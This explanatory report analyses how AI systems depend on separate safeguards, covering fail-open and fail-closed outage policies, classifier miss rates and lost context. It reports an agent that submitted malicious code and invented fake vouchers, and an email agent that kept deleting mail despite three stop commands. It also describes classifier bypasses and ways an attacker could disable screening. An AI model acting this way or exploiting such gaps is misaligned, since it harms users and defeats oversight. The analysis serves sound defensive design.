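# When one AI system's safety depends on another system staying up

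## How AI systems come to rely on separate safeguards

A chatbot or an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as running code or sending email) usually consists of several pieces of software. The main model writes the text or chooses the actions. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, but it doesn't always do so, so they add safeguards around it, such as a filter on what users type, standing instructions about what the model must not do, or a person who has to approve payments. Any of these can fail while the model keeps working. How safe the system is then depends on how much of its safety came from the safeguard that failed.

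A *safeguard* is a component separate from the main model that prevents or limits harm. Safeguards come in three kinds. A *guardrail* is an automatic check on a model's inputs, outputs or actions, and is often an AI model itself. *Context* is the material a model receives at run time (instructions, retrieved documents, memory, sensor data), and it acts as a safeguard when it includes information the model needs to behave safely. *Oversight* is monitoring, approval or intervention by a person or another AI system.

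AI developers now normally use safeguards both inside and outside the model. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a paper on attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads, describes the major labs and safety researchers as converging on safeguards spread across the model, the application and the monitoring. Even developers who give their models away expect this. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes that Meta's documentation for Llama 4, which anyone can download, stresses deploying the model inside a larger system with guardrails. The download includes the refusals trained into the model, but whoever deploys it has to add the other safeguards.

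### One request, from prompt to action

Suppose an employee types a question into a company's chat assistant. In the arrangement that Liao, in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, describes for the network company Cloudflare, the question doesn't go straight to the model. It goes to a proxy, a server that sits between two others and passes traffic along. The proxy first runs the prompt through Llama Guard 3 8B, a small model that Meta built to sort text into hazard categories, which runs on Cloudflare's own GPU service. If the verdict is "unsafe" and the customer has chosen to block that category, the request ends there. In Liao's example a user asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data without detection. Llama Guard files this under non-violent crimes, and the proxy returns an error without ever contacting OpenAI. (A customer can also choose merely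 to flag such prompts, in which case the log records them and they go through. A guardrail with that setting prevents nothing by itself.)

Before the employee's message reaches the model, the application usually adds a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It often also adds documents from a search of the company's files or notes from earlier sessions. This text comes from databases and search indexes, which can fail in their own ways.

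Then the model runs, in this case on another company's hardware. Its answer goes back to the proxy, which runs it through Llama Guard again before the employee sees it. A single exchange passes through the application, the proxy, the GPU service and the model provider, which belong to three different companies, with a network connection between each. The input and output checks use the same model on the same service, so a fault there can disable both.

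An assistant that can act as well as talk is subject to more checks. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an architecture in which a "scaffold" plans and proposes actions, while a "harness" controls the tools, permissions and network connections available to it. Before a consequential action, other models, ordinary software rules and independent verifiers supply evidence about its likely effects and whether anyone authorised it. The harness can then permit the action, demand a new plan, send the decision to a person or trigger a safe fallback. The safeguards already in use are simpler. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes the common arrangement as fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, one or more AI judges that read it, and sometimes a human reviewer.

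OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring system that inspects the model's written reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. The version OpenAI uses internally alerts staff, who can stop the work.

Some guardrails sit much closer to the model than Cloudflare's does. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company screens all Claude Fable 5.1 traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations as it computes. Traffic that the probe flags as related to cyberattack goes to a separate classifier model, and their combined outputs determine whether to block it. The probe needs little beyond what the model already needs, but the classifier is another model that somebody has to keep running.

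| Part | Kind of safeguard | Separate from the model? | What has to be working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output checks | Guardrail | Yes, often a service of its own | Proxy, classifier, its GPUs, the network |
| Activation probe | Guardrail | Only partly | The model's own servers and the code that acts on the reading |
| System prompt, documents, memory | Context | Yes; it arrives with each request | Databases, search index, the code that assembles the prompt |
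| Trained refusal | None; it is part of the model | No | The model |
| Action approval | Guardrail or oversight | Yes | Rule engine, judge models, a message channel, a person at the other end |
| Monitoring | Oversight | Yes | Logs, the monitoring model, staff on call |

### What makes something a safety dependency

A system has a *safety dependency* on a component C when it has some safety property P only while C performs its function. The test is whether the system would lose P if C were removed and everything else stayed the same.

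When most software dependencies fail, the product that relies on them stops working. If the model provider goes down, for example, the chat assistant stops answering, which is inconvenient but doesn't give anyone dangerous instructions. The proxy is the same kind of dependency, because all traffic passes through it. But if Llama Guard, the classifier behind the proxy, goes down, the proxy may forward prompts anyway, and the assistant will keep answering and look the same to the employee. Whether a product forwards or blocks prompts in that situation is a design choice, known as failing open or failing closed.

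Trained refusal differs from both because it is part of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Every copy of the weights includes it, and a server outage can't remove it. A clever user can still sometimes talk the model out of a refusal, which is called a jailbreak.

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of what the safeguards do. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable's classifiers as separate AI systems that stop the main model from responding to certain requests and hand those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In tests of version 5.1 with the safeguards off, the model wrote a full working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials, in a test setup without the browser's other defences. Anthropic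 reports that when the classifiers were on, they fired consistently across the cyber evaluations, and Fable's performance was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Since only the safeguards changed, Fable depends on them to give an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 would. The newest version keeps this arrangement, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) credits Fable's safeguards with making it possible to offer the model to all users.

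The experiment is limited because its benchmarks measure what the model can do when a tester asks, which isn't quite what a criminal would get out of it, and because Anthropic removes Mythos's safeguards on purpose, for vetted customers, so nobody is surprised by their absence. It is still much better evidence of a safety dependency than harm observed only with a safeguard off. Lu and Bengio describe an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the testers disabled the provider's cybersecurity classifiers to see the most an agent could do. The agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project and invented fake people to vouch for it. This may well be a safety dependency, but their account includes no matching run with the classifiers on, so it can't establish what they would have stopped.

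Whether a model that refuses most harmful requests unaided depends on its safeguards is determined by how strict P is. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in two settings, both without its production classifiers. With no system prompt, 94.67% of responses were harmless, compared with 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai with a near-final version of that site's system prompt. If P is "at least 90% of responses are harmless", the model meets it without the system prompt and so doesn't depend on it, but if P is "at least 99%", it does. The share of bad responses differs by a factor of about eleven between the two settings, though the percentages overstate the real harm because Anthropic grades deliberately harshly, and many of the failures were responses that discouraged drug use but gave too much procedural detail. Saying only that a system "depends on its safeguards" is therefore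 incomplete, and for a partly safe model it is more useful to ask how much worse its responses get without them.

A safeguard can also fail while it is running. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way in June 2026 to prompt Fable 5 past its classifiers, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic judged the bypass minor because weaker models could do the same things. The classifiers were working but misclassified the requests. The definition depends on whether C performs its function, so this counts as a loss of the safeguard on those requests. It needs to be recorded separately from outages, though, because the two have different causes and remedies, and a dashboard that tracks whether the classifier responds would show only outages.

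Lu and Bengio point out that the boundary of "the model" is relative, because a model plus its guardrails can become a single component in somebody else's larger system. A firm that buys access to Fable, for example, gets the weights and the classifiers as one product and may think of both as "the model". The product's safety still depends on the classifiers, but the firm can't see that dependency.

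### Defence in depth and the multiplication rule

Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long practised *defence in depth*, using several layers of protection, each able to stop an accident, so that no single failure is enough to cause one. AI developers now use the phrase too. Anthropic applies it to Fable 5, where no single mechanism is a perfect defence but the combination makes misuse very difficult. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's own alignment as "the primary lever" and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

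The argument for layering safeguards rests on how their failure probabilities combine. The probability that layers A and B both fail is the probability that A fails times the probability that B fails given that A has failed. If the failures are *independent*, meaning that A's failure carries no information about B's, the second probability is B's ordinary failure rate. Two independent layers that each miss one harmful action in ten will together miss one in a hundred.

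Yang tested whether multiplying two safeguards' miss rates predicts how often both miss, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The rule layer missed 75 of them (13.4%), and one of the AI judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about eight actions (1.4%). Both missed seven (1.3%), close to the prediction. Yang then paired two AI judges that each missed 10.5%. Multiplication predicts that both would miss about six actions, but both missed 29 (5.2%). When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

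These counts treat sending a case to a human as a catch, and nobody was adapting attacks to the gates. The good result for rules plus judge was also weaker on a third-party set of cases that were hard for every layer, where the pairs' failures were only about midway between independent and completely overlapping. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) states that a stack needs layers that fail on different inputs. It recommends measuring the assembled stack, because testing the layers separately doesn't establish the stack's robustness.

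The same rule applies to breakdowns. A component's *availability* is the share of time it works, and an *outage* is a period when it doesn't. A classifier with 99.9% availability is down for almost nine hours a year. Two such classifiers with independent outages are down together for about half a minute a year. If both run in the same data centre, their shared downtime could be much closer to nine hours.

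### What an outage adds

These pieces combine into a formula for a simple product, with one model that refuses some harmful requests and one guardrail that catches some of the rest. Let *r* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses by itself and *m* the guardrail's miss rate while it is running. Let *u* be the *exposure*, the share of time or requests in which the system acts while its safeguard is not working. Of all harmful requests, a share 1 − *r* gets past the model's own refusal. For a share 1 − *u* of those the guardrail is up and lets through *m*. For the remaining share *u* it is down and lets through everything. So:

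harmful outputs = harmful requests × (1 − *r*) × [(1 − *u*)*m* + *u*]

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 90% of them (*r* = 0.9). Its guardrail misses 5% of the harmful outputs it checks (*m* = 0.05) and is down for 0.1% of requests (*u* = 0.001), when outputs pass unchecked. These numbers are illustrative and describe no actual product. The model answers 100 of the requests, and the fraction of those answers that gets through is 0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.05095, which gives about 5.1 harmful outputs. A guardrail that never went down would have let through 5.0, so the outage adds about 0.1.

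The outage has a negligible effect on the average rate of harmful outputs, but while it lasts, the system produces 100 harmful outputs per 1,000 harmful requests, 20 times the usual 5. The average is adequate for tracking offensive replies over a year, but the rate during the outage matters more if the concern is a single attacker who gets an hour of unfiltered access.

The factor of 20 is 1/*m* and doesn't depend on *r*, so losing a better guardrail causes a larger jump in successes. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. For that technique *m* is below 0.01, and losing the classifier would multiply successes by more than a hundred if nothing else stood in the way. Outages also account for a larger share of the average harm as *m* falls. To contribute as much harm as ordinary misses, they would have to cover about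 5% of requests when *m* is 0.05, but only 0.1% when *m* is 0.001.

In the formula, *m* should be the miss rate on requests that the model *would answer*, because catching a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents nothing. Developers usually measure guardrails on all harmful requests together, which can give the wrong value for *m*. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, keeping the intent the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT model answered 12 of them when the wording was blunt and 340 when it was indirect, while the guardrails flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. On the indirect versions, each of the seven monitors in the main test caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered, by factors from 1.1 to 6.4.

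The factor of 6.4 is for Llama Guard 3, the model in Cloudflare's proxy. It flagged 15% of the indirect requests overall but only 4% of those that Gemma answered, so the right *m* is 0.96, not 0.85. (Karne set every monitor to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, which may not match Cloudflare's setting.) With *m* at 0.96, an outage multiplies harmful outputs by only 1.04, because the guard was providing hardly any protection. Even the best text guard, which caught 55% of the answered requests, gives a multiplier of only about 2.2. Karne then retrained one guard on requests at every level of bluntness, which raised its catch rate on answered requests from 24% to 89%. This makes the system much safer on an ordinary day, but it also raises the outage multiplier from 1.3 to about 9, because an outage now removes more protection.

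The other two quantities need similar care. A model's own refusal rate can depend on context. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the share of bad responses was about eleven times as high without a system prompt, which changes 1 − *r* in the formula even though the guardrail stays the same. Where possible, *u* should be based on harmful requests instead of hours. If attackers notice an outage and send ten times their usual traffic, an outage lasting 0.1% of the time affects about 1% of the harmful requests. In the worked example, it then adds about 0.9 harmful outputs instead of 0.1.

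Exposure depends on how the product handles downtime, as well as on how long the downtime lasts. The classifier with 99.9% availability is down for nearly nine hours a year. If the product blocks every request that comes back without a verdict, *u* is zero, and the only effect is that users lose service during those hours. If the product lets such requests through, *u* is 0.001.

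## What happens when a safeguard does not answer

A proxy sends a prompt to a classifier to get a verdict of safe or unsafe, and sometimes it gets neither. The classifier may have crashed, be too busy to return a verdict in time, or return text that the proxy's code can't read. To *fail open* is to let the request or action proceed when the safeguard gives no answer, and to *fail closed* is to block it. The Coder Cafe's *Fail open fail closed*, written by a Google engineer, explains that a system that fails open prioritises availability over control, and one that fails closed does the reverse.

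A product still does something when its safeguard returns no verdict, even if nobody chose that behaviour. In *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, Pan argues that almost no team can say whether its own product fails open or closed, because the behaviour usually comes from error-handling code. The product fails open if the routine around the classifier call logs errors and carries on, and fails closed if that routine turns any error into a refusal. Pan has no survey to support the claim about teams, but it's easy to believe because error-handling code runs only when something else has broken.

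A slow safeguard can have the same effect as a failed one, because the software that calls it waits only a limited time for an answer. Pan adds that teams tend to give a guardrail a fraction of the main model's computing capacity, so the guardrail fails first when traffic surges. If so, the share of *requests* that get no verdict is larger than the share of *time* the guardrail is overloaded, and an uptime figure understates the exposure.

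### Between blocking and letting through

The simplest response to a missing verdict is to ask again. Many faults last only seconds, so a retry delays the user only briefly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, retries a request that failed because of a temporary fault up to ten times, waiting longer each time. The waits matter because thousands of clients retrying at the same moment can crash a service as it restarts.

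If retries fail, the product can turn to a substitute check. Pan suggests pattern matching, stored verdicts for prompts that have come up before, or a smaller classifier that runs locally. In the formula for harmful outputs, the substitute's miss rate *m*′ then applies during the outage:

harmful outputs = harmful requests × (1 − *r*) × [(1 − *u*)*m* + *u* × *m*′]

In the earlier worked example, the model alone answers 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests, and 5 get through when the main safeguard is working. During an outage, a backup that misses 30% of those 100 would let 30 through, compared with all 100 if there were no backup. Even a crude backup is therefore worth having, if it keeps running when the main safeguard stops.

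An operator could also send *all* traffic to a weaker model while its classifier is down, as Claude Fable already does with flagged requests. Users would then get worse answers instead of none.

If nobody is waiting for a reply, the system can queue requests until the safeguard is working again. An agent that sends invoices overnight loses little by waiting, but the queue takes time to clear. If the safeguard classifier normally runs at 80% of capacity, an hour's outage leaves a backlog that takes four hours to clear, because only the spare 20% can be used for it.

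An agent can also continue work that does no lasting harm, such as reading files, and leave the rest undone, though a self-driving car may have to stop altogether. The agent can instead ask a person to make the decision the classifier would have made, which helps only if somebody is there and considers the question carefully.

### How four products behave

The companies below documented these behaviours in 2026. Defaults like these change often, sometimes from one month to the next.

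Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response has the usual success status code and the usual marker for a finished answer, and differs only in an extra field with the error message "The contents are not filtered". If the application doesn't check that field, the user gets the unfiltered answer. Microsoft advises developers to check for the message, and those who do can discard the answer, so that their application fails closed even though the platform doesn't.

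Google sells a screening service called Model Armor, which developers can put in front of its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists the conditions under which the platform processes a request without screening it: Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error, or isn't available in the region where the platform is running. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. "Occasionally" fits the first two conditions, but in a region without Model Armor every request goes unscreened, so *u* is 1. In the very similar case where Model Armor is available in the region but the customer's *template* (the file that specifies what to screen for) doesn't exist there, the request fails with an error instead.

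The same filter behaves differently again in Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, where the administrator chooses what happens when screening is unavailable. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*, apps configured through the programming interface block all interactions by default, including legitimate ones. The web console instructions tell administrators who want blocking to switch a toggle *off*, which suggests that apps set up there may allow unscreened interactions by default. Google has therefore shipped the same filter with both policies, and the product around the filter determines which one a customer gets.

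OpenAI publishes a free software library called Guardrails, which adds checks to a developer's calls to a model. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes two modes. In the default mode, if a guardrail fails to run, the library reports that it didn't trigger and the program continues. The library reports the same thing for a clean prompt, so code that looks only at this value can't tell whether the check ran. OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name. Unlike an overload, this error won't clear up by itself, so a developer who mistypes the name of the checking model has no working check until someone finds the typo. In the optional mode, the library raises an error that stops the call.

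OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict mode "fail-secure". The terms come from physical security, and *Reliability security and AI risk notes from infosec textbook* gives the standard example of an electronic door lock. A fail-safe lock opens when the power goes out so that people can escape, and a fail-secure lock stays shut so that a burglar gains nothing by cutting the power. Safety engineers call a machine fail-safe if it is harmless when it fails. The open lock qualifies because the danger it guards against is people being trapped in a fire. A content filter guards against what might get through, so failing open is harmful, and "fail-safe" here means roughly the opposite of what an engineer would expect. Someone choosing between the two settings by name could easily pick the wrong one.

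Claude Code mostly fails closed. In its *auto mode*, a classifier model reviews the agent's actions before they run, taking over a job that used to belong to the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order of decisions. Rules written by the user come first. Reads and edits inside the project folder then go ahead without review, with a few exceptions such as protected files. Almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. What happens when the classifier gives no usable verdict depends on the reason:

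| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier model is overloaded, times out or can't be reached | Leaves the action undone; Claude can retry, or carry on with read-only work |
| The classifier's reply is unreadable | Blocks the action |
| Anthropic's server, which can do the review instead, returns no verdict | Denies the action, and can stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row |
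| The server doesn't review this session at all | Falls back to its own classifier requests |
| The conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request, and the program can't shorten it | Asks the user; if there is no user to ask, leaves the action undone |
| The classifier is unavailable to review the final report of a subagent (a helper that Claude has delegated work to) | Passes the report on, with a note to verify the work |

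The last row is a small, reasonable case of failing open. Each of the subagent's actions has already gone through the same checks, so the missing review is an extra layer, and a warning replaces it.

Reads and project edits continue during an outage because they never needed the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that developers can review in-project edits through version control, which records every change to the code and can restore earlier versions. The same actions need classifier review in an outage as on a normal day, which is an advantage because Claude Code doesn't have to rely on a separate, untested set of emergency permissions. How Claude Code handles the actions that do need review still changes between versions. Anthropic's *Error reference* documents an earlier version in which an unattended run aborted when the conversation grew too long for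 the classifier, whereas now the run continues without the blocked action.

### The case for each policy

The argument for failing open starts with availability. A product that fails closed puts its model and its guardrail *in series*, meaning that it works only when both work. If their outages are independent, its availability is the model's availability multiplied by the guardrail's. If each is available 99.9% of the time, the product is available 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8% of the time, which means about 17.5 hours of downtime a year instead of 8.8 for the model alone. With five such services in series, the downtime is almost 44 hours a year.

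A product that fails open keeps its downtime at 8.8 hours, but it runs unscreened for the 8.75 hours or so that failing closed would have added. (If the model and guardrail always go down together, say because they share a data centre, those extra hours shrink towards zero and the choice hardly matters. The troublesome arrangement is a guardrail that goes down without its model.)

To get from there to "fail open", three further premises have to hold:

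1. Nearly all the requests that arrive during an outage are harmless.
2. The product's other protections stop most of the harmful ones.
3. The outage is short, and bad luck determines when it comes.

Most requests to an ordinary chat product are surely harmless, but one bad request in a million can outweigh the others if it is bad enough. Whether other protections suffice when a safeguard is down varies widely by system. Losing a guardrail as weak as Llama Guard 3 was in Karne's tests makes little difference, but Claude Fable relies on its classifiers to withhold working exploits, so its other protections don't suffice without them.

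The third premise is the weakest. Google's missing region and OpenAI's mistyped model name are both failures that last until somebody intervenes. An adversary, if there is one, can also choose when a failure happens. According to the notes on the security textbook, the main difference between reliability and security is that a designer concerned with reliability assumes some things will go wrong, while one concerned with security has to assume somebody could be trying to make them go wrong. If an attacker can overload a classifier, or find inputs that take it too long to judge, they can turn off screening at will in a product that fails open. None of the companies above has reported such an attack on its filter, so for now this is a reason for caution rather than a measured risk.

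The case for failing closed rests partly on the premise that delay does less damage than the harm the safeguard exists to prevent. This is true for an agent trying to delete a database, because the deletion can wait. It is much less clear for a hospital that uses an assistant to look up drug interactions, or a security team whose agent is containing a break-in. The case also rests on the premise that blocking draws attention. People complain quickly when a product stops, so the operator fixes it, whereas a missing filter bothers only the people harmed by it. That is plausible, and Google's 2025 outage, described below, was repaired very quickly.

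Failing closed also turns trivial faults into stoppages. Until Anthropic fixed the problem, an expired login token made every classifier request in Claude Code fail, and auto mode then denied every action that needed checking until the token was renewed. Pan raises the possibility of a deliberate attack, citing research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 wrongly flag over 97% of the requests that contained them. An attacker who plants such a string in a shared prompt template can shut a product down. But the guardrail still responds in this attack, marking the requests as unsafe, so a product that fails open would block them too. The research is therefore a reason not to rely on that classifier, but it offers little help in choosing between failing open and failing closed.

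Failing open and failing closed also harm different people. Downtime immediately and visibly hurts the company that runs the product, while a third party may bear the harm from an unscreened request. Under Google's terms for Gemini Enterprise, queries blocked while Model Armor is in use don't count as violations of the service guarantee, so a customer who chooses to fail closed bears the loss from those blocked queries. This may be part of why open defaults are so common.

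### Whether blocking leads people to switch checks off

Defenders of failing open also argue that users will turn off a check that keeps getting in their way, and a check that is permanently off protects less than one that occasionally lapses. This is a serious objection to failing closed. A check with 99.9% availability is down for about nine hours a year, so failing open leaves about 0.1% of requests unscreened. If failing closed leads even one user in a thousand to disable the check permanently, and that user sends an average amount of traffic, just as many requests go unscreened.

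The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve most commands. They approved 97% of these prompts, though they were more selective about whole plans, rejecting 39%. Many had arranged not to see the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

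Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

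These figures are consistent with people tiring of interruptions and removing them, but they don't prove it, because Anthropic didn't measure why users changed their settings. Some who skip all prompts may be working in a sealed-off test machine where little can go wrong. Anthropic also published the data to justify making auto mode the default.

More importantly, none of it concerns outages. A permission prompt interrupts a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day and requires a click, while a classifier outage stops certain actions for a few minutes, perhaps a few times a year. People may tolerate such rare stoppages, or one at a bad moment may prompt someone to look up the setting that disables the check. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare how many users leave auto mode during and after classifier outages with how many leave in an ordinary week, and whether they come back.

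The product's design limits the damage. When denials repeat, one remedy Anthropic recommends is to leave auto mode and approve actions by hand. A single key press switches the session to the mode that asks before most actions. The mode that skips checks isn't available from the keyboard unless the user enabled it beforehand. The argument also applies only where the user can turn the safeguard off, and someone chatting with Fable can't turn off its classifiers, however annoying an outage is.

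The tester study bears directly on one of the intermediate options, asking a person. Suppose the classifier goes down and the system asks people like the testers to approve the same 1,053 dangerous commands. They would let 910 through, compared with 116 when the classifier is working and all 1,053 when there is no check. Asking a person is therefore much closer to failing open than it looks. Users who see a prompt only during an outage might pay it more attention than someone seeing their fiftieth, but even early in a session the testers approved about five dangerous commands in six.

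### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

The largest recent example of a failed check taking down its product was unrelated to AI safety, but Google documented it unusually well. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that each one is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. On 29 May Google added a feature for new kinds of quota check. Engineers rolled it out region by region, but the new code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and no such change came during the rollout, so the rollout did not test it. The code also had no error handling and no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn it on for a few projects at a time.

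At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields went into the database that Service Control reads. The database copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, hit the faulty code and crashed, then restarted and crashed again. Requests that needed its approval failed. The outage affected outside companies including OpenAI and Shopify, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

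Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the faulty code within 40. Most regions then recovered. In the largest regions, including one in Iowa, all the restarting copies of Service Control queried the same database at once and overloaded it, because Google hadn't programmed them to wait for random, growing intervals before retrying. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the service that publishes such notices.

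Service Control failed closed, though apparently nobody intended that as a policy. The program that decided whether to allow requests was down, and nothing could proceed without it. According to Google's preliminary account, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, engineers restored service by bypassing the quota check that caused the problem. Among other remedies, Google undertook to automate this by splitting Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check breaks.

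Failing open is sensible for quotas. If the check lapses for an hour, some customers use more than their allowance, and Google can bill them or slow them down later, though Anthropic's gateway software for companies blocks requests when it can't read its spending records. But Service Control also handles authorisation, and a service that stops checking authorisation lets strangers into other people's data, so Google presumably doesn't mean that authorisation should fail open. The useful part of the remedy is isolating the checks, because a fault in the quota check then no longer affects authorisation, and each check can have its own policy for failures.

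The same goes for AI safeguards. A filter for rude language is like the quota check, because a lapse causes little more than some complaints. A classifier that keeps a model from helping to build a weapon is more like authorisation, because nobody can take the help back. If one service runs both and returns one combined result, the operator has to choose a single policy, which will be wrong for one of them.

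The engineer behind The Coder Cafe works on a Google service that approves or blocks disruptive operations, such as rebooting a machine. When the service can't reach something it needs for the decision, it blocks the operation. Postponing a reboot usually does little harm, but rebooting at the wrong moment can interrupt somebody's work.

Even when failing open is the right choice, it may not stay right for long. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) carries Google's account of a fault on 18 July 2025, when part of a network lost its connection to the equipment that controls it. The network failed open, and at 07:39 engineers saw no effect on customers. Eleven minutes later the layout of the network changed. Without working control, traffic took poor routes, some links became congested and customers lost data packets. Although a network differs from a content filter, an unscreened chatbot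 can follow the same pattern, with no visible harm until conditions change, for instance when users learn that the filter is down. An operator who fails open should therefore set a time limit, after which the product starts blocking or a person decides what to do.

### A rule for choosing

The choice can be put as a comparison of costs for a single request that arrives during an outage. Let *V* be the cost of blocking an ordinary request and *H* the harm from one harmful output. Let *q* be the probability that a request is harmful, that the model would answer it, *and* that the guardrail would have stopped it. Letting the request through costs *q* × *H* on average, and blocking it costs about *V*. So failing closed is better when

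*H* > *V* / *q*

If a share *h* of all requests is harmful, then *q* = *h* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *m*). Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, the model refuses 90% of those, and the guardrail misses 5% of the rest. Then *q* is about one in 105,000, and the operator should block if one harmful output is worse than 105,000 blocked requests. Usable help with a biological weapon is far worse than that, but an insulting reply is not. The numbers are invented, and putting *H* and *V* on one scale takes judgement, but the formula shows which quantities the decision depends on.

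The length of the outage doesn't affect the threshold, because a longer outage increases harmful outputs and blocked requests in the same proportion. If attackers learn of the outage and send ten times as many harmful requests, the threshold falls to around 10,500. A poor guardrail raises the threshold, because it makes little sense to halt a product for a guardrail that stops almost nothing. If the guardrail misses 96% of the harmful requests that the model would answer, as Llama Guard 3 did on Karne's indirect wording, one harmful output would have to be worse than 2.5 million blocked requests to justify halting.

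*H* depends on both how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone. If someone notices a reversible action in time, the only harm is the effort of undoing it. Queues and read-only work reduce *V*, the harm of stopping, so blocking is justified in more cases.

Designers should set the policy for each kind of action, not for the whole product. The system should stop (fail closed) when the worst outcome is severe or permanent and a delay is tolerable, as with payments, deletions and dangerous technical help. It should keep running (fail open), with a time limit and an alarm, when the worst outcome is mild or easy to reverse and people need the service. The difficult cases are those where stopping and continuing could both do serious harm, such as when an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records from one system to another. For these, designers have to work out beforehand a safe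 state that the system can reach and hold without its safeguard, then switch the safeguard off on purpose to check that the system gets there.

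## When a system loses the context that kept it safe

A language model keeps no record of earlier requests. Each time it runs, the surrounding software reassembles the whole prompt, and the model works only from that text and its trained weights. Any information it needs to act safely but didn't learn in training must therefore be in its context. For example, a company's system prompt may forbid its assistant to email contracts outside the firm. A pharmacy assistant may need a database record showing that two drugs are dangerous together, and an email agent may need the information that its user wants to approve deletions. Such context works only by changing what the model does, unlike a classifier, which checks the model's output.

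### How context goes missing

The search for the drug record may time out, or it may run normally and return the wrong documents. If the index is a month old, it lacks last week's safety warning. Long conversations create another problem because a model can process only a limited amount of text, called its *context window*. Some software makes room by deleting the oldest messages, which often contain the user's rules. Other software uses *compaction*, which replaces older messages with a summary, usually written by the same model. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarisation prompt when the default summary omits information needed later.

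The model usually continues in all these cases because missing text raises no error. A proxy that calls a classifier can detect that no verdict came, but a prompt without the rule is still valid. Even when a search fails with an error, the error reaches the model only if the developer's code passes it on.

*Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025) reports a test of a drug-safety assistant. The assistant correctly flagged 29 dangerous drug pairs for which it had retrieved evidence, but it called another 21 dangerous pairs safe when it had retrieved no evidence about them. A pharmacist would want to know whether the assistant had found a pair to be safe or had found nothing about it, but couldn't tell from the answer "safe".

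### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, had been trying OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, on a small test inbox. Yue then gave it a real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's posts of 23 February 2026, reproduced in Willison (2026), the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and started deleting email.

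Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It carried on until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down there. Goldman (2026) adds in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run in the test inbox for weeks and that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

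Accounts of the damage differ, though all trace back to Yue's posts. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete.

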